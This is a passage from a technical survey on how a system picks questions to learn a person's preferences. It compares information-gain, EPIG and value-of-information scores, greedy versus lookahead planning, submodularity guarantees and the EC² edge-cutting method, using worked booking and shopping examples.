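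Real pools of data can cause a milder version of this failure. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran a simulated two-class problem 100 times, choosing 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000. Parameter EIG (BALD) chose points at the extremes and predicted less accurately than random selection. It also got worse as the pool grew, since a bigger pool contains more odd points. EPIG avoided the problem. On three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, with 300 labels and 20 runs each, EPIG beat or matched BALD. With images of handwritten digits, its lead was largest when only 1s and 7s mattered but the pool held all ten digits. It kept its lead when the researchers drew the target images from the pool instead of the target distribution.

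None of these classification tasks involved preferences. The closest evidence on preferences is the simulation by Park and Collins, in which the best method for predicting new comparisons also selected queries for their information about a chosen set of comparisons. EPIG can also take more computation than BALD in classification, because it averages over target questions for every candidate.

The main idea behind EPIG predates the name. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1992 proposal by MacKay and adds a variant that measures information about the parameters but discounts whatever is irrelevant to a given test set.

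Neiswanger and colleagues build a method from DeGroot's general formula. The designer specifies the system's final task and the loss for it, and the entropy is the expected loss of the best final action. Under this definition, several familiar scores differ only in the final task.

| Final task | Loss | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Report a belief about θ | −log of the probability given to the true θ | EIG |
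| Report a belief about which option is best | −log of the probability given to the true best option | Entropy search |
| Pick any one option | Minus its reward | Knowledge gradient, or EVOI |
| Pick one of the options already tried | Minus its reward | Expected improvement |
| Pick k options and keep the best | Minus the reward of the best | A score for menus |

The last row shows how to build a score for a task that has no standard one. The system should include the likely favourite and a second option that looks good and tends to succeed when the first fails.

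### The case for aiming at the decision

The argument for a narrow target is that it wastes fewer questions. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) tested this argument in three simulations in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, using a method called GoBOED. GoBOED scores a design by the expected cost of the best decision after the data come in, among decisions that satisfy safety constraints under the posterior. A neural network, trained once, supplies an approximate posterior for any design and result. The method then differentiates through the decision problem to find how a small change in the design would affect the cost.

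Go and colleagues also prove a general version of the seat result. If the constraints depend only on certain linear combinations of the parameters, learning about anything else does not affect the direction in which the method adjusts the design. The proof does not cover nonlinear dependence.

In the first simulation, one sensor had to locate a source, and only the source's vertical position mattered. On a 7 × 7 grid of sensor positions, EIG peaked sharply at the centre, while the error in the vertical position was near its minimum along a broad horizontal band.

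In the second simulation, health officials can count infections in an epidemic once, on one of 15 days, and must then set quarantine rates that minimise economic cost and have a 90% chance of bringing the outbreak under control. EIG was highest on day 5, but the expected cost was close to its lowest from about day 7 to day 11, and the method's search selected day 10. In the third, a doctor takes one blood sample to find the smallest dose that meets the treatment targets with an 80% chance of avoiding a toxic peak. EIG was highest at hour 17, the cost was near its lowest from about hour 15 to hour 23, and the search selected hour 22.

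The most informative measurement fell outside the good window in the epidemic problem and inside it in the drug problem. Go and colleagues emphasise that the windows are wide, which gives planners some freedom over timing. But a flat cost curve also means that a design chosen for information alone may lose little. They plot the costs but don't give the size of the loss on day 5. Where no quarantine rate satisfied the constraint, they filled in the average cost of the other cases, which could hide differences between days. They compared their method only with EIG, and allowed only one measurement in each problem. Evaluating one day in the epidemic model took about 390 seconds, although the search needed only three to five steps.

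### The case for learning more than the decision needs

The oldest argument for seeking general information, made by Bernardo, is that the experimenter may not know what the results will be used for. An assistant that books a trip today may have to book a flight next month, and the seat question would then be valuable. If the right seat is worth w to the person and the wrong seat is worth nothing, the seat question has an EVOI of w/2, so it beats the destination question only if w is above 6. EIG ranks the seat question first whatever the value of w. A designer with even a rough idea of the later uses can do better by putting them into the reward, or into EPIG's target distribution, each weighted by its probability.

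A stronger argument is that some questions are useful only in combination. After one answer of "beach", a second destination question is worth nothing by itself, but a second and third together are worth 0.96, because both answers come back "mountain" 16% of the time and the assistant then switches from a trip worth 2 to one worth 8. A system that follows EVOI one question at a time would not ask the second question, whereas one that follows EIG would.

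Scores aimed at predictions can also miss useful questions. *When, Where, How* (2026), which adapts EPIG to networks pretrained on tables of data, notes that its score for a question and a target is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction for that target. Most questions about how reliable a person is meet this condition. Suppose half of all people answer truthfully and the other half answer at random, and the assistant can first ask a question whose answer it already knows. The reply alone gives no information about the person's destination. But asking this question before asking about the destination raises the information gained about the destination from 0.19 bits to 0.26, because a wrong reply shows that the person is answering at random. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) similarly criticises EPIG for ignoring how data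 help to learn a model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how the model generalises.

Those extra bits do not improve the booking, since the assistant would follow the destination answer either way. The bits would help if the assistant could also book a safe trip worth 7 to everybody. Checking first would then raise the expected value from 7.5 to 8, because the assistant could book the safe trip for anyone who failed the check.

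Li and colleagues combine both standards by scoring a query as the information it gives about a chosen quantity, multiplied by a weight, minus the expected regret of its outcome. In a simulated monitoring task, this cut the risk of the later decision by up to 39% compared with a greedy rule. In a search for active drugs, it found an average of 9.75 new chemical families, compared with 2.00 for greedy search. These findings suggest that ignoring information leads to worse results, but they do not show which information to seek. The designer still has to choose the quantity and the weight, which sets how much reward the system will give up for each bit of information.

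## One question at a time or planning ahead

EVOI scores a question as if the system had to decide right after the answer, and EIG measures only the information expected from that one answer. Most systems ask several questions, and the best first question may be useful only in combination with a later one, so finding it requires planning the whole conversation.

### The full sequential problem

A query policy is a rule for choosing the next question based on the questions and answers so far. It is more flexible than a fixed list because the third question can depend on how the person answered the first two. The horizon is the number of questions the system may still ask.

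Let V_n(p) be the expected reward of the final decision when the system has beliefs p and chooses its n remaining questions optimally. V_0(p) is the expected reward of the best option under p.

With n questions left, it picks the question whose answers lead, on average, to the most valuable beliefs:

V_n(p) = max_q Σ_y p(y | q) · V_{n−1}( p(θ | y, q) )

Dynamic programming solves these equations backwards. The system computes V_0 for every belief it might reach, uses the results to compute V_1, and so on up to the horizon. Greedy selection uses the same formula but puts V_0 on the right-hand side however many questions remain. If asking a question carries a penalty, the system subtracts it at each step and stops when deciding now is worth at least as much as continuing.

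The system needs to store only its beliefs p, because the posterior contains everything relevant from the earlier answers. Boutilier described elicitation this way in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models sequential decisions when the true state, here θ, is hidden.

When the only purpose is to learn, the reward for each question is the information it yields. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (Loxley and Cheung, 2021) covers this case for answers without errors. Its recursion adds the entropy of the next answer to the value of the beliefs that follow. A designer can use it to find the most information that a fixed number of questions can yield, or the fewest questions needed to reach a fixed amount of information.

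### How the tree grows

Planning ahead is difficult because the system might reach so many different beliefs. The site with 1,000 cameras has 499,500 possible pairs, each with two possible answers, so looking one question ahead takes 999,000 posteriors. Each of those has 999,000 successors, so looking two questions ahead takes about 10¹² posteriors, and three ahead about 10¹⁸. At a million posteriors a second, one question ahead takes about a second, two take 12 days, and three take more than 30,000 years. The order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior, so the system can merge some branches, but this reduces the count only by a factor of two at depth two and six at depth three.

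The number of possible question-and-answer sequences grows quickly even in small problems. Ten options make 45 pairs, and asking about eight different pairs allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preference Construction* that dynamic programming has to sweep through every combination of state and question, and may run out of computing budget before completing one sweep. Nearly all systems therefore choose questions greedily or plan only approximately.

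### When one step is too short

The holiday example shows what greedy selection can miss. Suppose the assistant asks about the destination several times, errors in the answers are independent, and the assistant then books the trip the person named most often.

| Destination questions | Value of the booking | Added by the last question | EIG of the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | | |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.278 bits |
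| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.182 bits |
| 3 | 8.96 | 0.96 | 0.133 bits |

An assistant that follows one-step EVOI therefore books after the first question and gives up 0.96, nearly a third of the first question's value.

Suppose the person has said "beach" once and the assistant may ask twice more. With probability 0.68 the person says "beach" again, and the belief in the beach rises to 94%. One more answer can't change the booking then, so the booking is worth 9.41. With probability 0.32 the person says "mountain", and the odds are even again. Booking at that point is worth 5, but asking the last question first raises the value to 8. The total is 0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 8 = 8.96, which is 0.96 more than the value of booking at once. One-step EVOI uses 5 instead of 8 for the even-odds case, so its total is exactly 8, the same as booking at once.

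The third question matters only if the first two answers disagree. A policy that asks it only in that case skips it 68% of the time and asks 1.32 extra questions on average instead of 2. If we subtract 0.6 for the burden of each answer on the person, always asking two more questions gives a net loss of 0.24, while the policy gives a net gain of 0.17.

### When greedy selection is optimal

If the goal is information, choosing one question at a time can be the best possible policy over any horizon. Pallone and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

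- **Linear utility.** The reward for an option is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ, as in OPEN.
- **Noise that depends only on the true answer.** People's errors depend only on which option they truly prefer, as they do under constant noise.
- **Freely constructed options.** The system can invent options with any features inside some range, so it can make the difference between two options point in any direction.

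Under the noise condition, the EIG of a question depends only on the error rates and the probabilities that the system gives to each option being the preferred one. The error rates stay the same throughout, so the highest possible EIG, known as the channel capacity, C, is the same for every question. Earlier answers change the system's beliefs, and therefore which question reaches C, but they don't change C.

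EIG adds up across questions, and each question's EIG is at most C bits, so no policy can expect to remove more than K × C bits of uncertainty with K questions. A greedy system that finds a question with an EIG of C every time reaches this limit, so planning ahead could not improve on it.

If answers are 80% accurate on every pair, C is 0.278 bits, so removing 10 bits of uncertainty takes at least 36 questions on average, as in the thousand-camera example. The greedy system achieves this minimum.

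The proof still needs a question that reaches the ceiling to exist at every step. For pairs with the same error rate on both sides, this means a question where each option is equally likely to be preferred. Let w be the difference between the two options' features, and suppose option a has a 70% chance of being preferred under the system's beliefs. Swapping the options turns w into −w and the 70% into 30%. If θ has at least two features, the system can rotate w gradually into −w. When its beliefs about θ are spread smoothly, the probability changes continuously, so it must pass through 50% on the way. The system then picks any option inside the permitted range and places the second a short distance away in the direction that gives 50%. Pallone and colleagues extend the result to questions with more than two options.

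When the error rates differ between the options, the best split is no longer 50-50, and there may be no pair that achieves it. For example, if only people who prefer the right option make mistakes, 20% of the time, the ideal question has about a 56% chance that the left option is preferred. But if the system's beliefs about θ are symmetric around zero, every pair is 50-50. The loss in this example is small, since each question yields 0.610 bits instead of the maximum 0.618. Pallone and colleagues show that, in general, entropy can still fall at a steady rate.

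### What breaks the argument

The proof also assumes that the person picks the better option 80% of the time, even when the two options in the constructed 50-50 question are almost identical. Under the logistic model, the answer to such a question would be close to random.

Under logistic noise, the most information a question can yield also depends on what the system has already learned. In the reply-length example, with a best estimate of 0.8 for θ, the best pair yields about 0.02 bits when the standard deviation of the system's beliefs is 0.2, but only 0.005 when it is 0.1. Under constant noise, the best question for a θ with several features yields 0.278 bits however precise the beliefs already are. The proof that greedy selection is optimal relies on this fixed maximum, so it doesn't apply under logistic noise, though greedy selection may still do well.

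With a fixed list of options, the system may have no 50-50 pair to ask about, but a slightly uneven pair is almost as informative. At 80% accuracy, a pair with a 60-40 split yields 0.268 bits, or 96% of the maximum, and a 70-30 split yields 0.236. A 90-10 split yields only 0.105. Pallone and colleagues bound the loss by the squared distance from the ideal split, so little information is lost at first if the list is large. As the system learns, though, it can predict the answers to more of the listed pairs, and fewer balanced ones remain.

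The first question can affect how much the next one reveals. Suppose that one traveller in three wants a hotel pool and one in three wants a gym, that these wishes are independent, and that everyone answers truthfully. The assistant can ask about the pool, about the gym, or whether the person wants at least one of them. Five people in nine would say "yes" to the combined question, so it has the highest EIG, 0.991 bits against 0.918 for each of the others. A greedy assistant therefore asks it first. But 44% of the time the answer is "no", which settles both wishes, so the second question adds no information. The expected information from two questions is 1.53 bits for the greedy assistant and 1.84 bits for one that asks about the pool and then the gym. Under further conditions, diminishing returns limit how far a greedy system can fall behind the best plan.

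An answer can also make later questions impossible. *Finding Optimal Measurement Sequences for Broken or Constrained Measuring Devices* (Loxley, 2026) studies a device that reports, without error, whether a number between 0 and 1 lies to the left or right of a chosen point. The device stops working after its first "left". With two measurements, a greedy user splits the range in half each time and gains 1.5 bits on average. The best plan starts at one third, which makes an early breakdown less likely, and gains 1.58 bits on average. With eight measurements, the best plan starts at one ninth and averages 3.17 bits, while greedy splitting never averages more than 2 bits however many measurements the user plans. If the device doesn't break, greedy splitting is optimal. A shop whose customers leave after a question they dislike faces a similar problem.

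### From entropy to wrong predictions

A lower entropy is hard to interpret in terms of what the system gets right. Pallone and colleagues therefore also study misclassification error, the chance that the system, after its questions, wrongly predicts which of n randomly drawn options the person prefers. Whatever the policy, they show that

error after K questions ≥ (H_test − K · C − 1) / log₂ n

where H_test is the average uncertainty, before any questions, about the person's choice in the test. A system therefore can't predict well without first removing enough entropy.

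Suppose the test has 16 options, each equally likely to be the favourite, so H_test is 4 bits. If pairwise answers are 80% accurate, the error after five questions is at least (4 − 1.39 − 1)/4, or 40%. After 11 questions the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. It is also uninformative when the test has only two options, because H_test is then at most 1 bit. The bound is loose because it treats every bit learned about θ as useful for the test question.

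Pallone and colleagues then compared greedy EIG with a greedy rule that picks the question expected to reduce misclassification error most. They call this rule a knowledge gradient policy, but it targets prediction error, whereas the knowledge gradient in Bayesian optimisation targets reward. The options were 13,108 physics papers described by their topics, and simulated readers answered with constant noise. For each question, both rules searched the combinations from a random sample of 15 papers. Over 100 runs in each setting, each rule did slightly better on its own measure, but the two stayed close at every level of noise and prior knowledge.

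The EIG rule takes much less computation. With 15 papers there are 105 pairs to ask about, and the other rule must check each of them against 105 test pairs, for a total of 11,025 calculations. The EIG rule could search every pair among 149 papers with about the same number of calculations. Pallone and colleagues think it would probably perform better under an equal budget, but they did not run that test. Every test question had two options, the case where their bound is uninformative, so the theorem doesn't explain the empirical finding that the two rules perform similarly. Neither rule plans ahead, so the simulation doesn't measure how much worse greedy selection is than planning ahead.

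Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy to decide how many options a question should offer. If the error model stays the same, offering three options always gives more expected bits than offering two. But when answers were noisy or the prior was already informative, pairs reduced prediction errors faster, and in the noisiest setting the systems learned nothing from three-way questions.

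### Looking ahead on a budget

The most direct remedy is to look two questions ahead. In the holiday example, this finds the 0.96 after one answer of "beach". It fails after two answers of "beach", because the next two answers can at most bring the odds back to even, so the search gives them a value of 0. Three more questions would add 0.23, because about 4% of the time all three answers are "mountain" and the booking changes. In this example, a system that looks d questions ahead stops once one trip leads by d answers.

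For the camera site, even two-step search takes too much computation unless the system shortlists candidates. A shortlist of 50 pairs at each step requires computing about 10,000 posteriors instead of 10¹². Choosing the shortlist by EIG about the decision would keep questions that need a follow-up to be useful, which one-step EVOI would discard.

Rollouts look further ahead by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all. For each candidate question, the system draws an answer from its current beliefs, continues the conversation to the horizon using a simple rule for choosing questions, and records how well it ends. It repeats this many times and picks the candidate with the best average result. The computation for one simulated conversation grows linearly with its length, while the full tree grows exponentially.

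The benefit of planning ahead depends on how much early choices constrain later ones. Loxley and Cheung report that approximate planning roughly halved the number of measurements in a search task where an agent could only search near its current position. They also note that greedy methods did about as well as planning in earlier studies of paths for robots that monitor the environment. A preference system can usually ask about any pair at any time, so planning would probably help it less than it helped the search agent.

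Wang and colleagues tested planning on preference questions directly. Their system assumes the Bradley-Terry model and scores questions by how much they reduce the variance of its beliefs about the person's value function. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which builds a tree of possible questions and repeats four steps:

1. It moves down the tree, favouring questions that have done well so far and questions it has rarely tried.
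2. It adds a new question to the tree.
3. It fills the remaining turns with random questions, simulates the answers, and computes the fall in variance at the end.
4. It credits that result to every question on the path.

After 300 rounds, the system asks whichever first question had the highest average result. The researchers found that a larger budget did not significantly improve performance.

The tests used simulated people who chose among 6 to 10 options with 2 to 5 criteria and answered 2, 4, 6 or 8 questions. Tree search ended with a lower variance than random questions in 588 of 640 runs, and lower than the strongest one-step rule in 466. Its lead grew with the number of questions in most settings, as one would expect if planning helps. But looking exactly two steps ahead gave no significant gain over looking one step ahead. The two-step version of the strongest rule had a lower variance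 than the one-step version in only 312 of the 640 runs.

These results don't isolate the effect of planning, because tree search optimized for variance while the one-step rules optimized for other targets, such as the entropy of the predicted answers to all pairs. This gave tree search an advantage on the variance measure whether or not it looked ahead. Tree search also beat the strongest one-step rule on the entropy of the pairwise predictions, though by a smaller margin, winning 408 of 640 runs. Wang and colleagues did not include a one-step rule that optimizes for variance, which would have shown how much of the lead came from planning.

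Three hundred simulated conversations are also few for a tree this large. With ten options, there are 45 possible first questions, so each gets fewer than seven simulations on average. Every simulation needs an updated posterior, which Wang and colleagues report takes under a second to compute, so choosing a single question could take up to five minutes if the simulations ran one after another. That is too long for someone waiting to answer, which is one reason to train a policy on simulated people before the conversation starts.

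## Submodularity and guarantees for greedy selection

Planning ahead is usually too slow, so a designer needs to know how much a system can lose by choosing one question at a time. The loss can be large when questions are useful only in combination. If each question adds less the more the system has already asked, several theorems bound the loss.

### Diminishing returns for a fixed set

Suppose the system has to choose all its questions before hearing any answers, as in a printed questionnaire. Let F(S) be the value of asking a set of questions S. F is submodular if adding a question to a set gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first one:

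F(S ∪ {q}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {q}) − F(T), whenever T contains S but not q

Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that information about θ has this property if the answers are independent given θ. Under that condition, the noise terms of the questions in a set simply add up. The gain from adding q to S is therefore

H[y_q | y_S] − H[y_q | θ]

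The first term is the system's average uncertainty about the answer to q given the answers to S, and more answers cannot raise this average. The second term is the noise in the answer to q, which does not depend on S. So the gain can only shrink or stay the same as S grows, and it shrank each time the holiday assistant repeated the destination question.

As an example where the questions differ, suppose a person has one of six equally likely value profiles (settings of θ) and always answers truthfully. The system may ask two of these three questions.

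| Question | Profiles that answer "yes" | EIG if asked alone | EIG added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 1 bit | |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.459 bits |
| C | 3, 4 | 0.918 bits | 0.459 bits |

Greedy selection takes A first and then either of the others, for a total of 1.459 bits. B and C together sort the six profiles into three groups of two, which gives 1.585 bits. The greedy pair therefore provides 92% as much information as the best pair.

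Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best value when F is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as the set grows. Let OPT be the value of the best set of L questions and S the greedy set so far. Adding the whole best set to S would raise the value to at least OPT. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of its L questions add up to at least the gap, OPT − F(S), so at least one of them gains 1/L of the gap or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step closes at least 1/L of the remaining gap, and after L steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/L)^L of OPT. This guarantees 75% for two questions, 65% for ten and at least 63% for any number. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant for problems of this kind, unless P = NP.

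By the same reasoning, no set of L questions can be worth more than the current value plus the L largest gains now available, and the system can compute this bound as it goes. After question A, the bound for two questions is 1 + 0.459 + 0.459 = 1.918 bits. The system can therefore guarantee, without trying every pair, that its final 1.459 bits are at least 76% of the best possible. Golovin and Krause (2010) note in *Adaptive Submodularity* that in practice such bounds can be much tighter than the general guarantee.

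Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. The natural rule is then to pick the question with the largest gain per unit of effort, but this rule alone does not keep the guarantee. Krause and Guestrin restore the 63% guarantee by trying every group of three questions as a starting point and completing each with the greedy rule, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of candidates. They also give a much faster method that guarantees half that percentage.

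The guarantee depends on what the information is about. Suppose the holiday assistant is booking for a couple and only needs to know whether both partners prefer the same destination. If their preferences are unrelated, one partner's answer gives no information about that, while both answers together determine it. Krause and Guestrin's counterexample has the same structure. The answers are independent given both partners' preferences, but not given whether those preferences match, so a later answer can add more information than an earlier one. Narrowing the target of EIG stops it from rewarding irrelevant information, but can also remove the guarantee. EVOI has no such guarantee even for the plain holiday booking, where repeating the destination question adds 3, then 0, then 0.96.

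### When the system sees each answer

Unlike a fixed questionnaire, an adaptive system can choose each question based on earlier answers. With the six profiles, it can ask A first, then B after a "yes" or C after a "no". Asking two questions this way gives 1.918 bits, more than the best fixed pair and as much as all three questions together.

The difference can be far larger. Suppose a shop wants to find the most a customer would pay, out of 1,000 equally likely amounts, by asking "would you pay more than this?" Ten questions are enough if it chooses each one after hearing the last answer. If it has to print the questions in advance, it needs all 999 to be sure of finding the amount. Ten printed questions can sort customers into only 11 groups, so they yield at most 3.5 of the roughly 10 bits needed. Here, a guarantee of 63% of the information from the best fixed set is weak compared with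 what the best adaptive policy achieves.

Golovin and Krause extended submodularity to policies. Let h be the history of questions and answers so far, and let Δ(q | h) be the expected gain from asking q next, under the posterior that h produces. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(q | h) ≥ Δ(q | h′), whenever h′ continues h

The condition must hold for every history that could occur, not just on average, and whether it holds depends on the prior. Suppose a news site wants to show a reader as many articles as possible that the reader likes, and the reader is equally likely to enjoy every article in a series or none of them. The first article has an expected value of 0.5. If the reader likes it, the next has a value of 1. If the site already knew the reader's taste, each article would add the same amount, so the rise comes entirely from learning.

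If the objective is adaptive submodular and no question has a negative expected gain, the greedy policy gets at least 63% of the value of the best policy with the same number of questions. With twice as many questions as the best policy, it gets at least 86%. If each chosen question is only guaranteed to have at least half the gain of the best available one, the guarantee for equal numbers of questions falls to 39%. Golovin and Krause apply this last result to moderately wrong priors, since errors in the prior matter only through the errors they cause in the estimated gains.

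Customers may leave at any moment, so a shop may care about the value reached after every question, not just the last. For that case, Golovin and Krause add up the shortfall from the maximum value after each question and prove that the greedy policy's total is at most four times the smallest possible.

Diminishing returns also reduce computation. A question's gain cannot have risen since the system last computed it, so the old value is an upper bound on the current one. If that bound is below the gain of a question the system has already re-evaluated, the system doesn't need to recompute it. Skipping these calculations made greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-placement problems.

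### How many questions to reach a goal

Often the designer wants the system to reach a goal in as few questions as possible, rather than do its best with a fixed number. Suppose the objective takes whole-number values and reaches the same maximum, Q, for every possible person. If the goal is to identify one of n equally likely profiles, for example, the objective can be the number of profiles ruled out, and Q is n − 1. The bounds below limit the greedy policy's expected number of questions to some multiple of the best policy's.

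| Bound | First stated | Q = 1 | Q = 5 (six profiles) | Q = 999 (a thousand cameras) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln Q | 2010 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | Disproved |
| (1 + ln Q)² | 2017 | 1 | 6.8 | 62.5 | Disproved |
| 4(1 + ln Q) | 2022 | 4 | 10.4 | 31.6 | Stands |

Golovin and Krause originally claimed the first bound, which matches a known result for problems without uncertainty. In 2017 Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause then published a revision with the squared bound and left open whether the original bound was true. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved the third bound differently, by comparing the chance that each policy is still unfinished at each point in time. Their method also bounds the average squared number of questions, which matters if a few very long conversations would do more harm than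 many slightly long ones.

Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, then showed that both earlier bounds are false. Their counterexample can be retold with hotels. An assistant offers a guest one hotel after another until the guest accepts. There are four features, and the guest wants each independently with probability 28%. The guest accepts any hotel that has at least one wanted feature.

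- **Hotel a:** pool and sea view
- **Hotel b:** gym and breakfast
- **Hotel c:** pool and gym
- **Fallback:** an offer that everybody accepts, but that costs as much as 3.6 ordinary offers

Each hotel initially has a 48% chance of being accepted, so the greedy policy may start with hotel c. If the guest refuses c, hotels a and b each have only one feature left that the guest might want. The best order is a, b and then the fallback, with an average cost of 2.50. The order c, a, b and then the fallback costs 2.88 on average, which is 15% more. The hotels tie for the greedy policy's first choice here, but a small change in the costs would make the worse order the only greedy one.

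The goal in this example is a single acceptance, so Q is 1, and both older bounds would imply that the greedy policy is optimal. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger example where the greedy policy costs 30% more than the best policy. The constant in front of 1 + ln Q must therefore be between 1.3 and 4. The original bound does hold when the outcomes of different questions are independent, but a person's answers are not, since they all depend on the same θ.

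### Why information gain and EVOI do not qualify

Information gain is submodular for a fixed set of questions but not adaptive submodular, as the six profiles show. At the start, question B has an EIG of 0.918 bits, because a third of the profiles answer "yes". If the system asks C first and the answer is "no", profiles 1, 2, 5 and 6 remain. B splits them evenly, so its EIG rises to 1 bit. The same can happen with almost any question whose answer is easy to predict at first but becomes harder to predict later.

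A different objective, the prior probability of the profiles that the answers rule out, avoids this. At the start, B rules out an expected 0.444 of the prior probability. After a "no" to C, it rules out an expected 0.333, because less probability remains. Golovin and Krause prove that this objective is adaptive submodular when each profile fully determines the answers.

The greedy policy for this objective is generalised binary search, which asks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. For truthful yes/no answers, that question also has the highest EIG, so the guarantee for this objective also covers greedy selection by EIG. Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004) had already proved, without adaptive submodularity, that the expected number of questions is within a factor proportional to ln(1/p_min) of the minimum, where p_min is the probability of the least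 likely profile. The flaw found in 2017 does not affect those proofs.

EVOI has no such guarantee, because its marginal returns can increase even over a fixed set of queries. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best policy on some problems that lack adaptive submodularity. Their examples resemble treasure hunts in which the answers to a group of questions together encode a location, but no single answer reveals anything about it.

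### Where greedy selection fails badly

A preference system has to choose a decision, which rarely requires identifying θ exactly because many values of θ lead to the same decision. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, group the hypotheses into classes, one for each decision, and ask queries until only one class is left. They give two constructions in which familiar rules for choosing queries do very badly.

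For generalised binary search, suppose a site has 1,000 equally likely favourites and only needs to know whether the customer's favourite is the camera on special offer. It can ask "is it this one?" about any camera, so one question about the special offer would be enough. But every question initially splits the possibilities 1 to 999, so binary search ranks them all equally. If it leaves the special offer until last, it asks about 500 questions on average.

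Measuring information about the class fixes that case. The special-offer question settles the class, while a question about any other camera gives almost no information about it, so the special-offer question scores far higher. The other construction defeats this fix, and EVOI with it. Retold for the same site, there are 1,024 cameras, which ten yes/no features are enough to tell apart, and the site wants to find the customer's favourite. Half of all customers misread the feature questions and give the opposite answer every time. The site can ask:

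- a calibration question, which shows whether the customer reverses answers
- ten feature questions, which the customer answers truthfully or in reverse
- "is it this one?" for any camera, which everybody answers truthfully

The best plan asks the calibration question and then the ten feature questions, 11 in all. The calibration question gives no information about the favourite on its own, and neither does any feature question asked before it. So a rule that scores each question only by the beliefs about the favourite after one answer will go through the cameras one at a time, and needs at least 512 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues prove this for every greedy rule that scores a question by any formula based only on the resulting beliefs about the classes. The ratio of the rule's questions to the best plan's grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of hypotheses.

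Maximizing EIG about all the unknowns, including whether the customer reverses answers, works well in this second case. The calibration and feature questions each give 1 bit, so the system asks all 11 and finishes. The same target fails in the special-offer case, where the system behaves like binary search, so neither target for EIG is safe in both cases.

### Cutting edges

Golovin and colleagues replace information with an objective that respects the classes and still has diminishing returns. They call the method equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². It works as follows:

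1. List the hypotheses and group them by the decision that suits each one.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. For each possible question, work out the expected weight of the edges that the answer would cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
4. Ask the question with the highest expected weight per unit of cost.
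5. Stop when no edges are left. Every remaining hypothesis then calls for the same decision.

Suppose the system has to choose between two recommendations, one that suits profiles 1 and 2 and another that suits the other four. There are 2 × 4 = 8 edges of equal weight.

| Question | Edges left after "yes" | Edges left after "no" | Expected edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 |
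| C | 0 | 4 | 5.3 |

EC² asks B and is finished. Binary search prefers A, which splits the profiles evenly, and needs 1.5 questions on average.

EC² also passes the calibration test. The calibration question halves the hypotheses, which removes 75% of the edge weight because an edge survives only if both its ends do. "Is it this one?" removes about 0.3%. The objective therefore rewards a question for narrowing the hypotheses even when beliefs about the favourite have not yet changed.

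Golovin and colleagues prove that the edge objective is adaptive submodular, but they use the flawed theorem to conclude that EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best policy. The theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues also covers the edge objective, which depends only on the answers so far, and gives a bound four times as large. For the 1,024 cameras, with two kinds of customer for each, this bound is 65 times the optimum, while the rule that EC² is meant to improve on needs about 47 times the optimum. The catalogue must have about 2,000 cameras before the bound guarantees that EC² is better. In the example, EC² finishes in 11 questions, far fewer than its bound allows.

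### What edge cutting does with noise

A noisy answer does not rule out a hypothesis, so EC² treats each possible sequence of answers as a hypothesis of its own. For example, if a person will get exactly one of N answers wrong, each preference becomes N hypotheses, one for each possible mistake, all in the same class.

When the answers are so noisy that even all of them together would leave doubt, each class contains the answer patterns that would lead the system to the same decision if it had asked every question. For example, the holiday assistant has three independent destination questions, each 80% accurate. There are eight possible answer patterns, four with a majority for the beach and four with a majority for the mountains. EC² asks two questions, stops if the answers agree, and asks the third if they don't. This gains the extra 0.96 that one-step EVOI misses.

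When the list of questions is long, it is strange to require the same decision that asking all of them would produce. If the assistant could ask about the destination 101 times, EC² would keep asking until 51 answers favored one trip, long after the remaining doubt had stopped mattering. EC² can account for each question's cost when ranking questions, but it never compares that cost with the value of a better booking.

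There can also be too many answer patterns to list, so Golovin and colleagues developed a faster approximation, EffECXtive. It scores a question by the expected decrease in 1 − Σ p², where each p is the current probability of a class. This is DeGroot's formula with this measure of uncertainty in place of entropy.

The researchers tested EffECXtive on choices between lotteries that paid −10, 0 or 10 dollars, where the aim was to find which of four economic theories best described a person's choices. With 1,000 simulated people, answers drawn from a logistic model and known parameters for each theory, EffECXtive identified the right theory most accurately, followed by information gain and then random questions. Uncertainty sampling, binary search and EVOI did worse than random. When the parameters were uncertain too, information gain came out slightly ahead of EffECXtive. The researchers then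 used EffECXtive to ask 11 real people 30 questions each, and expected value, the simplest theory, fitted seven of them best. They ran no other method on real people, so only the simulations compare the methods.

EffECXtive chooses queries using only the beliefs about the classes, so it also fails on the calibration construction. It performs well on lotteries but has no guarantee.

### When several decisions are good enough

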